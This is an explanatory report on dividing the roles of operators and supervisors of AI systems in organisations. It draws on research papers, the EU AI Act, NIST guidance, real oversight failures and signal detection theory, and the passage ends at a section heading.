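# Operators and Supervisors of AI Systems: Dividing the Two Roles and Deciding When One Person Can Hold Both

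## What operators and supervisors of AI systems do

An organisation that uses an AI system usually needs to fill two roles. The operator does a task with the system, and the supervisor watches the system for risks and steps in when it goes wrong.

In a benefits office that uses an AI tool to rank new claims by urgency, the operator is the caseworker who reads the files from the top of the list and decides each one. The supervisor is a colleague who checks the tool itself, for example whether it keeps pushing people with irregular incomes down the list or whether the rankings shifted after the last software update. The supervisor can correct a ranking, ask the developer for a repair or switch the tool off.

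The line between the roles blurs when the caseworker notices that a claim near the bottom of the list is plainly urgent and moves it up, because the operator is then briefly doing a supervisor's work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for oversight. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and stresses that oversight does not arise by accident. An organisation has to designate people for it, train them and give them a place in its structure. By this standard, a caseworker who happens to catch an error is useful but does not become a supervisor by doing so.

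Supervisors tend to be either experts in the task, who can judge whether an output is right, or people specially trained to spot AI failures, according to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025). One person or a team can do the job. An operator may simply be a user of the system, with no duty to oversee it, according to *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025). Other names for the supervisor in the literature include "overseer" and "oversight person".

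### The task layer and the oversight layer

Gaube and colleagues describe the arrangement as two layers, one inside the other. The inner task layer contains the task, the AI system, any people who work with it, and the rules and procedures around them. The outer oversight layer contains the supervisors, any dashboards or warning tools they use, and its own organisation, with reporting lines and time set aside for oversight.

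A supervisor monitors the task layer, assesses the risk against the goals of the oversight, and decides whether to intervene. Any intervention changes the task layer, so the supervisor then checks it again. The task layer includes people and procedures as well as software, so the fault may lie entirely outside the AI system. In the benefits office, for example, the tool might rank files well while hurried caseworkers never get past the first twenty. A supervisor who looked only at the software would miss that the workload needs to change.

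One of the paper's examples is a tool that analyses head CT scans for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. The radiologists and emergency clinicians who read the scans with its help belong to the task layer. The oversight layer includes a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and a clinical safety officer who watches for drift, the gradual change in how well a model performs.

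This model describes roles, and one person can fill more than one of them. A radiologist who spots a wrong finding, overrides it and reports the pattern to others is working in both layers. A person who is both operator and supervisor of the same AI system holds a combined role. Whether an organisation should allow this is a separate and contested question, and it is hard to think about clearly without first describing the two roles separately.

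Oversight itself comes in at least three layers, on this account:

- Real-time oversight checks single outputs as they occur, so that someone can halt or change one before it does harm. A radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on a particular patient is doing this.
- Systemic oversight checks patterns over many outputs and leads to changes in the system, the task or the organisation. A designer who notices drift and retrains the model is the standard case.
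- Compliance oversight checks that people and systems keep to rules and contracts. A hospital compliance officer might use patient reports to order a retraining.

(Gaube and colleagues describe compliance oversight as real-time monitoring too, which sits oddly with their own example of the hospital officer. The purpose of the check separates it from the other layers better than its speed does.)

Their hiring example illustrates all three. An AI system analyzes recorded job interviews, transcribes them and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 percent. Its developers trained the scoring component on 1,000 earlier applicants. Poor audio makes the transcripts less accurate, and they are less accurate still when the applicant's first language is not English. These errors can lower the applicant's score. The hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to invite and is also the real-time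 supervisor.

| Layer | Who | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager | Transcription errors, sound quality and accent, one applicant at a time | Ignore the score and assess the applicant independently |
| Systemic | Technician | Benchmarks over time, such as shifts in the scores of different groups | Warn the others, or stop the scoring |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Whether reported problems amount to unfairness | Warn the others, stop the scoring, propose a fix |

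Writing the roles down showed that having two formally designated overseers could divide responsibility so much that neither acted. More staff would not have solved this problem, and the team concluded that the example needed clearer role definitions.

### Required approval and corrective intervention

Knowing which layer a person sits in does not tell us what happens if that person does nothing. To find out, Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose asking whether the output would still occur without the person.

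If the system's output cannot take effect without the person, the person's contribution is a required approval, commonly called "human-in-the-loop". If the output would occur anyway but the person can stop or change it, the contribution is corrective intervention, commonly called "human-on-the-loop". Baum and Laux compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch. Suppose the benefits tool also drafts decision letters. A caseworker who must click "approve" before a letter goes out is a gate, while someone watching letters that go out at five o'clock unless stopped is a switch.

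A computer that acts only if a human approves can look much the same on a screen as one that acts unless a human vetoes it within a limited time, so the difference is easy to miss. An influential scale of automation levels places the first just one step below the second. Baum and Laux argue that this step is a change of kind, because when the human doesn't respond, the first computer does not act and the second does.

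The test applies to individual decisions, and a single system can make several kinds. In their example of a self-driving car, the car changes lanes only with the driver's approval. It chooses its own route around traffic, but the driver can override it. In an emergency, it brakes too fast for anyone to correct, although the driver may be able to adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand. Asking whether "the system" has a human in the loop isn't useful here, because the driver has a different role in each decision.

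Timing also affects what a person can correct. Someone who can act before an output takes effect can protect the person it concerns. A reviewer who reads the logs every Friday can change next week's rankings, but it is too late to change last Tuesday's. Baum and Laux count both kinds of intervention as corrective, although the Friday review corrects only the process, not the decisions already made.

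A supervisor may watch, find nothing wrong and do nothing. If the organisation requires a sign-off, the sign-off is a gate, however routine it has become. Otherwise, the watching makes no causal difference to that output. Baum and Laux still do not think it idle, because the supervisor would have intervened if the output had been faulty, and much of good oversight consists of staying alert without needing to act.

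Their most consequential claim is that oversight is always corrective. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to monitor operations consciously and intervene where necessary, so as to reduce AI-induced risks substantially. A person who must click "approve" on every case but does so without judgement is a necessary part of the process but not an overseer.

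Baum and Laux's view is somewhat at odds with the framework of Gaube and colleagues, which they both co-wrote. In that paper's air traffic control example, every decision by a controller to accept or override an AI suggestion counts as oversight. On Baum and Laux's stricter view, a controller whose acceptance the process needs is part of the process, and oversees it only to the extent that they also monitor it from outside. The two accounts are probably compatible, since a controller who really checks a suggestion takes part in the process and oversees it in the same act. The stricter view is still safer for assigning roles, because whoever assigns them has to ask what the approver does besides approving. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) has already taken up the stricter view, and predicts that oversight of AI agents will spread from high-risk uses to less critical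 tasks.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Being able to intervene is only part of what a supervisor needs. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can reliably achieve this only if four conditions all hold: power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. Real failures of each are easy to find, several of them in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own data protection authority.

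Power to change the outcome ("causal power" in the original) means that the supervisor's actions can change the system or its effects. A supervisor does not meet this condition if the stop button does not work or if nobody is allowed to use the override. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined the support they received. Client advisers had formal authority to override it, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

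A supervisor also has to know enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. Sterz and colleagues call this "epistemic access" and do not require perfect knowledge. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers use a tool that scores the likelihood of severe violence by an intimate partner. Many reportedly lacked the training to interpret the scores, and they sometimes followed the scores uncritically.

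Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Uber shared the blame, since US investigators also found that its design did not do enough to keep the driver's attention on the road. Sterz and colleagues observe that if a job is so dull that a normal person cannot stay attentive, oversight will be ineffective no matter who does it.

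The last condition is that the supervisor wants to reduce the risks, with due regard for the other interests at stake. A supervisor with ill will fails this condition, and a performance target can also lead a supervisor to fail it. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a computer compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported and sent debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. A second role can distort a supervisor's intentions in a similar way, which is one reason for the dispute over combined roles.

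Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so a supervisor needs to be effective enough for the setting. They don't specify how effective is enough, which leaves a gap for anyone who has to sign off an arrangement. They also hold that moral responsibility requires power, knowledge and self-control, so an organisation that appoints a supervisor without the power to change anything has not passed on the responsibility, even if the job description assigns it to the supervisor.

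The EDPS lists the same four conditions, except that it replaces Sterz and colleagues' self-control with "agency", meaning that the person is able to override the system when appropriate. A manager who used only the EDPS list could meet every condition and still put a supervisor in front of a screen that no one could watch for eight hours.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output, threatens several of these conditions. In the definition that Sterz and colleagues adopt, people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

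Supervisors find it harder to stay attentive when a system works well. If a tool is nearly always right, it is rational to focus on other things, and if nothing bad happens for a while, inattention becomes a habit. Psychologists call this "learned carelessness". The supervisor then no longer has the knowledge the role depends on, and may lose the motivation to regain it.

Expertise offers limited protection against accepting wrong outputs. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience. People who distrust a system or overrate themselves make the opposite error and override correct outputs.

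Automation bias also explains how a required approval becomes a formality. The EDPS argues that if a person approves an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. It advises deployers to presume that this is the case wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, and to arrange oversight as if the system were acting alone.

### Other meanings of "operator"

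In this report, "operator" means the person who carries out a task with an AI system. Lawyers, regulators and AI companies often use the word for someone else.

In the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, "operator" refers mainly to businesses and public bodies. The definition, point 8 on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. A provider is an organisation that builds an AI system, or has one built, and then markets it or brings it into use under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that the collective term lets legislators write common provisions for everyone in the supply chain while still giving each role its own obligations. In the benefits example,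 the software company and the benefits agency are both operators in this sense, but the caseworker, as an employee, is not.

The Act does not use "operator" consistently. Recital 73, part of its explanatory preamble, calls for systems that respond to "the human operator", which can only mean a person at the controls. The EDPS goes further and uses "human operator" for the supervisor, the person who monitors a system and can intervene.

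AI laboratories use the word "operator" in their own sense. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, defines operators as the companies and individuals that access the model through its programming interface, typically to build products. Users are the people who talk to those products. A lone developer can be both, because the role depends on the part someone plays in the conversation, whatever kind of entity they are.

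So if a contract makes "the operator" responsible for monitoring an AI tool, that could mean the agency, the caseworker or the colleague who checks the rankings, depending on whose definition the drafters used.

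## What each role must do, in law and in practice

Whoever assigns the roles of operator and supervisor has to write down what each person does, knows, may decide and can see. Gaube and colleagues drew up a template for this at a 2025 research seminar and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and radiology. The template describes the people in both roles under the same headings (competence, authority, responsibility and intentions), then lists the signals a supervisor receives and the channels for reporting problems.

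### The two job descriptions

For a manager, the template comes down to five entries per role. In the benefits office, the caseworker and the colleague who checks the ranking tool might have these:

| | Operator (caseworker) | Supervisor (colleague who checks the tool) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Decide claims with the help of the ranking; report odd rankings | Monitor the tool, assess risks, intervene, check whether the intervention worked |
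| Competence | Casework; how to read the ranking and where it is weak | Enough casework to recognise a bad ranking; the tool's typical errors; reading trends |
| Authority | Disregard the ranking and take a claim out of order | Correct rankings, restrict the tool or switch it off, ask for a repair |
| Information | One file at a time, with its rank | Rankings, overrides and complaints across many files |
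| Reporting line | Team leader for casework, supervisor for problems with the tool | A manager who can act on a finding |

The caseworker has to report an odd ranking that turns up in the day's files, but looking for odd rankings is the supervisor's duty.

The main fault to look for in such a description is a duty that the person has no means to carry out. Gaube and colleagues offer questions that help find it. For monitoring, they ask whether supervisors have the right information, can notice the relevant cues in it and can interpret them correctly. For intervention, they ask whether supervisors are able to act and whether the action is viable in the circumstances. For example, a supervisor with sixty cases a day will hardly ever use an override that takes ten minutes.

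Both descriptions should also specify when to act. According to the EDPS, many organisations deploy automated systems without clear protocols for intervention, and staff can't tell whether they are expected, or even permitted, to challenge an output. The hiring example in the template leaves the decision to each supervisor's discretion, which is easy to write but harder to follow. A rule such as "tell the developer if more than five rankings a week need correcting" at least gives the supervisor a justification for acting.

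The template has an entry for the supervisor's reporting line but no guidance on whom the supervisor should report to. The Robodebt reviewers worked under targets that rewarded volume, so it seems wise to choose a manager whose results don't depend on how many claims the office closes. A small office may have no such manager, and writing "be fair" into the job description is a weak substitute. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals, set in human resources and lending, in which participants tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness even when those interests were only implicit.

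### The head-CT example

The AI tool in the radiology example marks suspected bleeding on head CT scans, moves those scans up the worklist, and drafts wording for the report. It performs worse on scans blurred by movement or taken after surgery, and its performance can change when a hospital changes its scanners or protocols. When it misses a bleed, the scan gets no priority, and the missing flag can reassure the radiologist who eventually reads it.

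Besides the senior radiologist and the clinical safety officer, the completed template lists "reporting radiologists" as the real-time supervisors. The radiologist on the emergency shift is therefore both operator and supervisor.

Gaube and colleagues put senior radiologists and safety staff in a single entry with shared powers. A hospital would have to divide that entry between them, for instance like this:

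| | Emergency radiologist | Senior radiologist | Clinical safety officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Operator and real-time supervisor | Systemic supervisor | Systemic supervisor |
| Tasks | Read each scan, write the report, correct or ignore wrong AI findings | Audit diagnoses and look for recurring errors | Watch for drift, assess the harm from error patterns, investigate incidents |
| Competence | Reading head CTs under time pressure; the tool's limits | The same, plus auditing | Clinical risk assessment; how the tool's performance can change |
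| Authority | Override, ignore or hide the AI output; escalate urgent findings | Limit the tool to certain patients; change reading protocols | Suspend the tool; require an update or retraining |
| Information | The scan, the AI output, the patient's history and earlier scans | Logs of AI outputs and radiologists' responses; replayed cases | Alert rates, turnaround times, incident reports, IT tickets |
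| Reporting line | Senior radiologist, through discrepancy reports | Radiology governance committee | Clinical safety board |

Even this division leaves open who can suspend the tool immediately. In the paper's walk-through, a governance committee limits the tool to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions, informs the digital team and reports to the vendor. The senior radiologist and the safety officer also have some power over the tool, which makes four people or bodies in all. The job descriptions should name someone who can suspend it at any hour without calling a meeting.

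All four worked examples give real-time oversight to the person who uses the system. The hiring manager oversees the applicant scores, the air traffic controller the suggested flight paths, the patient the insulin pump and the radiologist the scan findings. This pattern probably reflects convenience, since the user is present, sees each output and knows the task. Gaube and colleagues do not present it as a finding, and it is not evidence that the arrangement works. The higher layers of oversight involve other people. For compliance oversight in air traffic control, the template specifies "clear separation between compliance and operational roles".

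### The five abilities in Article 14

The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight cover "high-risk" systems, which include tools for sifting job applicants and many AI-based medical devices. Adding a supervisor doesn't take a system out of this category. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a legal commentary on the European Commission's draft guidelines, reports that the Commission classifies a system the same way whether or not a person is involved.

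Article 14 mainly binds the provider, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Its fourth paragraph, set out on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page, lists five abilities that the system must give its supervisors, "as appropriate and proportionate":

1. They can understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance.
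2. They can remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations for people to decide on.
3. They can interpret the output correctly. For the head-CT tool, that includes knowing whether a score of 70 percent means that seven in ten such scans really show a bleed.
4. They can decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse an output.
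5. They can intervene in the system's operation or stop it, with a button or a similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state. For the head-CT tool, a safe state might be a worklist that staff sort by hand.

The first three abilities listed in Article 14(4) concern knowledge and the last two concern power. The list therefore covers two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, but barely touches the other two, self-control and fitting intentions. A supervisor who is aware of automation bias can still give in to it at the end of a long shift, and nothing in the list deals with performance targets that reward quick approval. A deployer who relies on Article 14(4) has to address these points separately.

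The fourth and fifth abilities may also belong to different people. The emergency radiologist can override the tool on any scan, but someone more senior must decide whether to stop it for the whole hospital. The Act refers to "natural persons" in the plural and does not say that each of them needs all five abilities. A hospital can therefore probably divide the abilities among several people, as long as somebody holds each one. No court has confirmed this reading.

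### The deployer's duties in Article 26

Only the deployer can decide who may press a stop button that the provider has built. Under Article 26(2), as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

Article 26 does not define competence, training, authority or support. The first three correspond directly to entries in the job descriptions. Support is the vaguest and the easiest to neglect, and presumably covers time, information and backing from managers. An emergency radiologist with forty scans waiting may be competent, trained and authorised but still lack support.

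The Act sets a lower bar for an operator who has no oversight duties. Article 4, on "AI literacy", used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) weakened this duty. Organisations must now take measures that support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. Someone in a combined role must still meet the higher standard in Article 26.

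Article 26 contains several other duties. They fall on the organisation, but a person has to carry them out, so most of them belong in somebody's job description:

- Use the system according to the provider's instructions.
- Make sure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as the deployer controls it.
- Monitor the system. If there is reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use.
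- Report a serious incident to the provider immediately, then to the importer or distributor and the authorities.
- Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as the deployer controls them.
- Before using the system at a workplace, inform the affected workers and their representatives.

The duty to suspend is hard to meet if the only people who notice the risk have no power to stop the system. An emergency radiologist who can override individual findings but cannot suspend the tool needs a quick way to reach a colleague who can.

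### Whether the Act bars a combined role

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 bars an operator from being the supervisor, and the 2026 amendments did not change either article. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and activities when they put the provider's oversight measures into practice.

The Act's preamble allows for some overlap between the roles. Recital 73, which refers to "the human operator", also discusses the special rule that two people must verify a biometric match, and says that one of them could be the person operating or using the system. A recital does not create a rule of its own, but this one would make little sense if the Act required operators and supervisors to be different people.

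The provider's instructions and other laws can limit the deployer's freedom, however. Under Article 14(3), the provider may identify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and under Article 26(1), the deployer must follow the instructions for use. If the instructions for a head-CT tool call for a second reader who did not write the report, the hospital can't give both jobs to one radiologist. Anyone considering a combined role should read the instructions first. Article 26(3) also preserves duties under other EU and national law, so a sector's own rules may require separate people even where the AI Act does not.

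A combined role can also fail the test in Article 26(2). An employer who adds "and AI oversight" to a caseworker's contract without providing training or extra time breaches the Act. The breach is the lack of training and support, so appointing a separate supervisor without them would be just as unlawful.

More official guidance should follow. The amended Act provides for Commission guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, and those guidelines would be the place to address combined roles. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, instead cover which systems count as high-risk.

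### Two people for remote biometric identification

The Act sets a minimum number of people for one use, remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by features such as their faces, usually by comparing them with a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

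This rule requires a second opinion but does not divide operators from supervisors. According to Recital 73, the two people may come from the same organisation, and automatic entries in the system's logs can be enough to record their separate checks. Two operators at neighbouring desks could therefore satisfy the rule, but the deployer would still need a supervisor to watch whether the system misidentified some groups more often than others.

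Article 14(5) is less clear about how separate the two checks must be. The EDPS describes two versions of the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks an important decision. In the sequential version, one person decides and another confirms or challenges the decision. In the parallel version, both judge at the same time without knowing each other's answer, so neither can sway the other. The word "separately" fits the parallel version better, but Article 14(5) does not forbid the second person from seeing the first person's verdict.

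The rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The exception applies only where EU or national law treats the two-person requirement as disproportionate, so a police force can't exempt itself. It is still a large exception, because a false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

Article 26(10) requires investigators who use a high-risk system to search recorded material for a particular suspect or convicted person to get authorisation from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. They must request it in advance or within 48 hours. The first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence is exempt. If the court or authority refuses, investigators must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it.

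### When the rules apply

The obligations in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but standards and national authorities were not ready, and the July 2026 regulation postponed them. The new dates, on which the Official Journal of the European Union and artificialintelligenceact.eu agree, depend on the type of system:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and remote biometric identification.
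- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. A head-CT tool would normally belong here.

If a system is on the market before the date the rules take effect for it, the rules apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore keep using an unchanged hiring tool after December 2027 without taking on the duties in Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities, such as benefits agencies, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

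The regulation also allows the Commission to limit certain requirements for Annex I products where other EU product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. The provisions it may limit include Article 14 but not Article 26, so a hospital that uses a high-risk tool will still have to assign competent supervisors even if the design rules for medical AI change.

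### The draft standards

Much of the missing detail should come from technical standards. If a provider follows a harmonised European standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

The relevant draft for human oversight is EN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, published it on 7 August 2026 as part 3 of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October. The contents list DIN has released includes headings on "Overload and conflict", "Review of oversight assignments" and testing for automation bias. Other headings (disregard, override, reverse, safe state) closely match the fourth and fifth abilities in Article 14.

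Only the part on remote biometric identification has a heading on the independence of reviewers. The standard may still restrict combined roles elsewhere, since the headings don't show what the clauses require. "Conflict" could mean a conflict of interest or two alarms that contradict each other. The text may also change in response to the comments.

A second document, the draft international standard ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is for organisations of all types and covers the whole life cycle of an AI system. A 12-week ballot on the draft opened on 24 November 2025. As its title indicates, it offers guidance, so an organisation could use it to design roles but not to prove compliance with the AI Act.

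### Guidance from NIST and the EDPS

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The framework recommends that organisations have policies and procedures to define and differentiate the roles and responsibilities of people who work with AI systems and those who oversee them (GOVERN 3.2). It also recommends that organisations define, assess and document their oversight processes in line with their own policies (MAP 3.5).

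To "differentiate" the roles, an organisation must describe each one separately, but it does not obviously have to assign them to different people. It could satisfy GOVERN 3.2 by giving one employee both job descriptions, if it made clear which tasks belonged to which role. NIST and the AI Act thus both leave the organisation to decide whether one person can hold both roles.

The EDPS's 2025 paper recommends training supervisors in how the system works, what its limits are, which actions they may take and how to regain control. The training should also include examples of real failures, because research has found that seeing a system fail during training can reduce automation bias. Supervisors also need to know which kind of error matters more. A false fraud alert inconveniences a bank customer, while a missed cancer in breast screening can be fatal.

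The EDPS also warns against giving every check the same amount of time. A reviewer can confirm at a glance that a photo shows someone driving, but needs longer to judge whether the driver is breaking the law. A job description that promises "adequate time" is therefore less useful than one that sets a maximum number of cases per shift for each type of decision.

In 2026 the EDPS followed this with a checklist for EU institutions. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), the checklist covers documented governance, training, escalation procedures, logs, appeals and failure analysis. It also covers whether the people reviewing outputs have the authority to override, suspend or disregard them. DLA Piper considers it useful well beyond the EU institutions.

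The firm also notes that a reviewer who disagrees with the system may have to justify the decision more fully than one who agrees. If approving takes one click and overriding requires a written explanation, a busy reviewer has a reason to approve. The organisation could ask for a short reason for both or for neither. It will still want to record overrides, because they help show whether the system and its supervisors are working properly.

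### Responsibility without authority

The most damaging mistake in defining these roles is to assign a responsibility without the authority to carry it out. In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school-leaving grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, which could easily have looked like oversight from outside, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

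A single employee in that position may also take the blame. In a 2019 paper, M. C. Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the human closest to an automated system absorbs the moral and legal blame when the system fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. Gaube and colleagues cite Elish when they warn that individual overseers can become scapegoats for designers or organisations.

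Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, is one of Elish's cases. The automation failed and the pilots suddenly had to take over, which people do badly. The EDPS attributes the pilots' failure to respond effectively partly to poor understanding of the automated systems and reliance on them. "Pilot error" describes what happened in the cockpit but not who designed the handover or who decided on the training.

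A combined role makes this kind of blame especially convenient, because the organisation can hold the person closest to each mistake responsible both for making it and for failing to catch it. A separate supervisor can also be blamed this way, as the Uber safety driver's case shows. That driver was also at fault, so the idea of a moral crumple zone doesn't excuse everyone at the controls.

The EDPS recommends looking for the root cause after a failure. If a controller misses a critical alert, the investigation should ask why the system let alerts pile up and why the procedures did not help, not only why the controller didn't act. An organisation can ask similar questions before anything goes wrong. For each outcome the supervisor must answer for, the job description should name the power, information and time the supervisor needs to change it. If any of these is missing, the organisation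 should supply it or reduce the duty. A supervisor who can't suspend a tool can still have a duty to report a problem, but whoever receives the report is then responsible for what happens next.

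## Which risks an operator can detect and which need a separate supervisor

Clear job descriptions help only if each person can notice the risks they are supposed to report. Operators can usually tell when a single output is wrong, because they know the task and have the case in front of them. They have difficulty noticing that a system treats two groups differently, that it has slowly got worse, or that they have fallen into bad habits with it. These problems show up when someone compares many cases or observes the work from outside, so somebody has to do that.

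### Hits, false alarms and thresholds

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing this kind of work with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty. A person watching an AI system sees many outputs, most of them correct, and has to decide which ones to flag. Each decision ends in one of four ways:

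| | Person flags the output | Person lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| Output is correct | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the person flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the person flags. Measuring detection takes both rates, since a caseworker who flags every ranking has a hit rate of 100 percent without distinguishing wrong rankings from correct ones.

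The theory explains the two rates by two properties of the person. Sensitivity is how well the person can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The threshold, also called response bias, is how much evidence the person needs before flagging something. Suppose every output gives the person some impression that it might be wrong. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the impressions overlap, and the person flags whatever exceeds the threshold. Sensitivity, written d' ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

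d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. It gives 0 for 50 percent, about 1 for 84 percent and about −1 for 16 percent, so someone with 84 percent hits and 16 percent false alarms has a d' of about 2. Someone who flags at random has equal hit and false alarm rates and a d' of 0. Excel's NORM.S.INV function does the conversion.

The same two rates give the threshold:

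c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A positive c means that the person is reluctant to flag, and a negative c means that the person flags readily.

A manager who tells staff to be more vigilant may only lower their threshold for flagging an error. They will then catch more errors and raise more false alarms, but will be no better at telling real errors from false alarms. Improving that ability takes better information, better training or a different person.

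For the same reason, a test of supervisors has to include correct outputs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, warns that a test which scores only the errors people catch rewards suspicion. The paper also counts some well-meant interventions as false alarms, such as cancelling something that broke no written rule. The right response in that case is to raise the matter with the person whose decision it is.

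The paper also deals with hit rates of 100 percent, which make d' infinite. If a test contains only five errors, many people will catch all five. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, so five out of five becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 92 percent. A test with more errors is still better.

### An example with 10,000 decisions

As a made-up example, suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 wrong. An experienced operator and a specialist in AI failures who doesn't know the field each check all 10,000 decisions.

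| | Operator | Specialist without domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 5% |
| Sensitivity (d') | About 2.5 | About 1.4 |
| Wrong decisions caught | 160 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
| Correct decisions flagged | 490 of 9,800 | 490 of 9,800 |
| Share of flags that are right | 25% | 14% |

The specialist misses 120 errors, three times as many as the operator. The specialist could match the operator's 80 percent hit rate by lowering the threshold, but at a d' of 1.4 the false-alarm rate would rise to about 29 percent. Someone would then have to re-examine roughly 2,850 correct decisions flagged by mistake.

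Even the operator raises about three false alarms for every error caught, simply because errors are rare. A manager who looked only at the flags might conclude that the operator was too fussy. Whether that is true depends on what each kind of mistake costs. According to the theory, a person should flag an output when the evidence is more than a certain number of times likelier to come from a wrong output than from a correct one. That number is:

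(correct outputs ÷ wrong outputs) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

In this example, correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. The operator's two rates imply that they flag a decision once the evidence is about 2.7 times as likely to come from a wrong decision as from a correct one. That threshold is best if a miss is about 18 times as bad as a false alarm. The operator should probably flag far more if the system reads head CT scans and a miss leaves a bleed untreated, and should flag less if a miss only delays a claim until the next day.

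The example favours the operator because it concerns single decisions in a field the operator knows. It leaves out problems that can't be seen in any single decision.

### Whether the evidence reaches the person

The three preconditions for monitoring from Gaube and colleagues also apply to detecting errors. A cue that signals the error must be available, and someone must notice it and interpret it correctly. Useful cues include an output that breaks a rule of the field, a confidence estimate, a shift in the usual spread of outputs, and a difference between the cases the system learned from and those it now receives.

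Suppose the benefits tool has started pushing claims from people with irregular incomes down the list. The caseworker works from the top, so these claims never appear on the screen and the caseworker sees no sign of the problem. A weekly chart of rankings by type of income would show it, but a caseworker with a full list may never open the chart, or may open it and decide that these claims are just less urgent.

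An operator who lacks a cue needs new data, one who overlooks it needs a better display or more time, and one who misreads it needs training or clearer standards. It helps to find out which precondition fails before appointing a separate supervisor, because a supervisor who receives the same incomplete data will miss the same problem.

An operator can also miss a mistake because the evidence arrives too late. If the head-CT tool misses a small bleed and the radiologist agrees with it, the best evidence of the mistake may be a second scan two days later. By then the radiologist may be off shift and never hear about it. Someone who regularly compares reports with later scans would have the evidence, though too late to change the first report.

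### What each person knows

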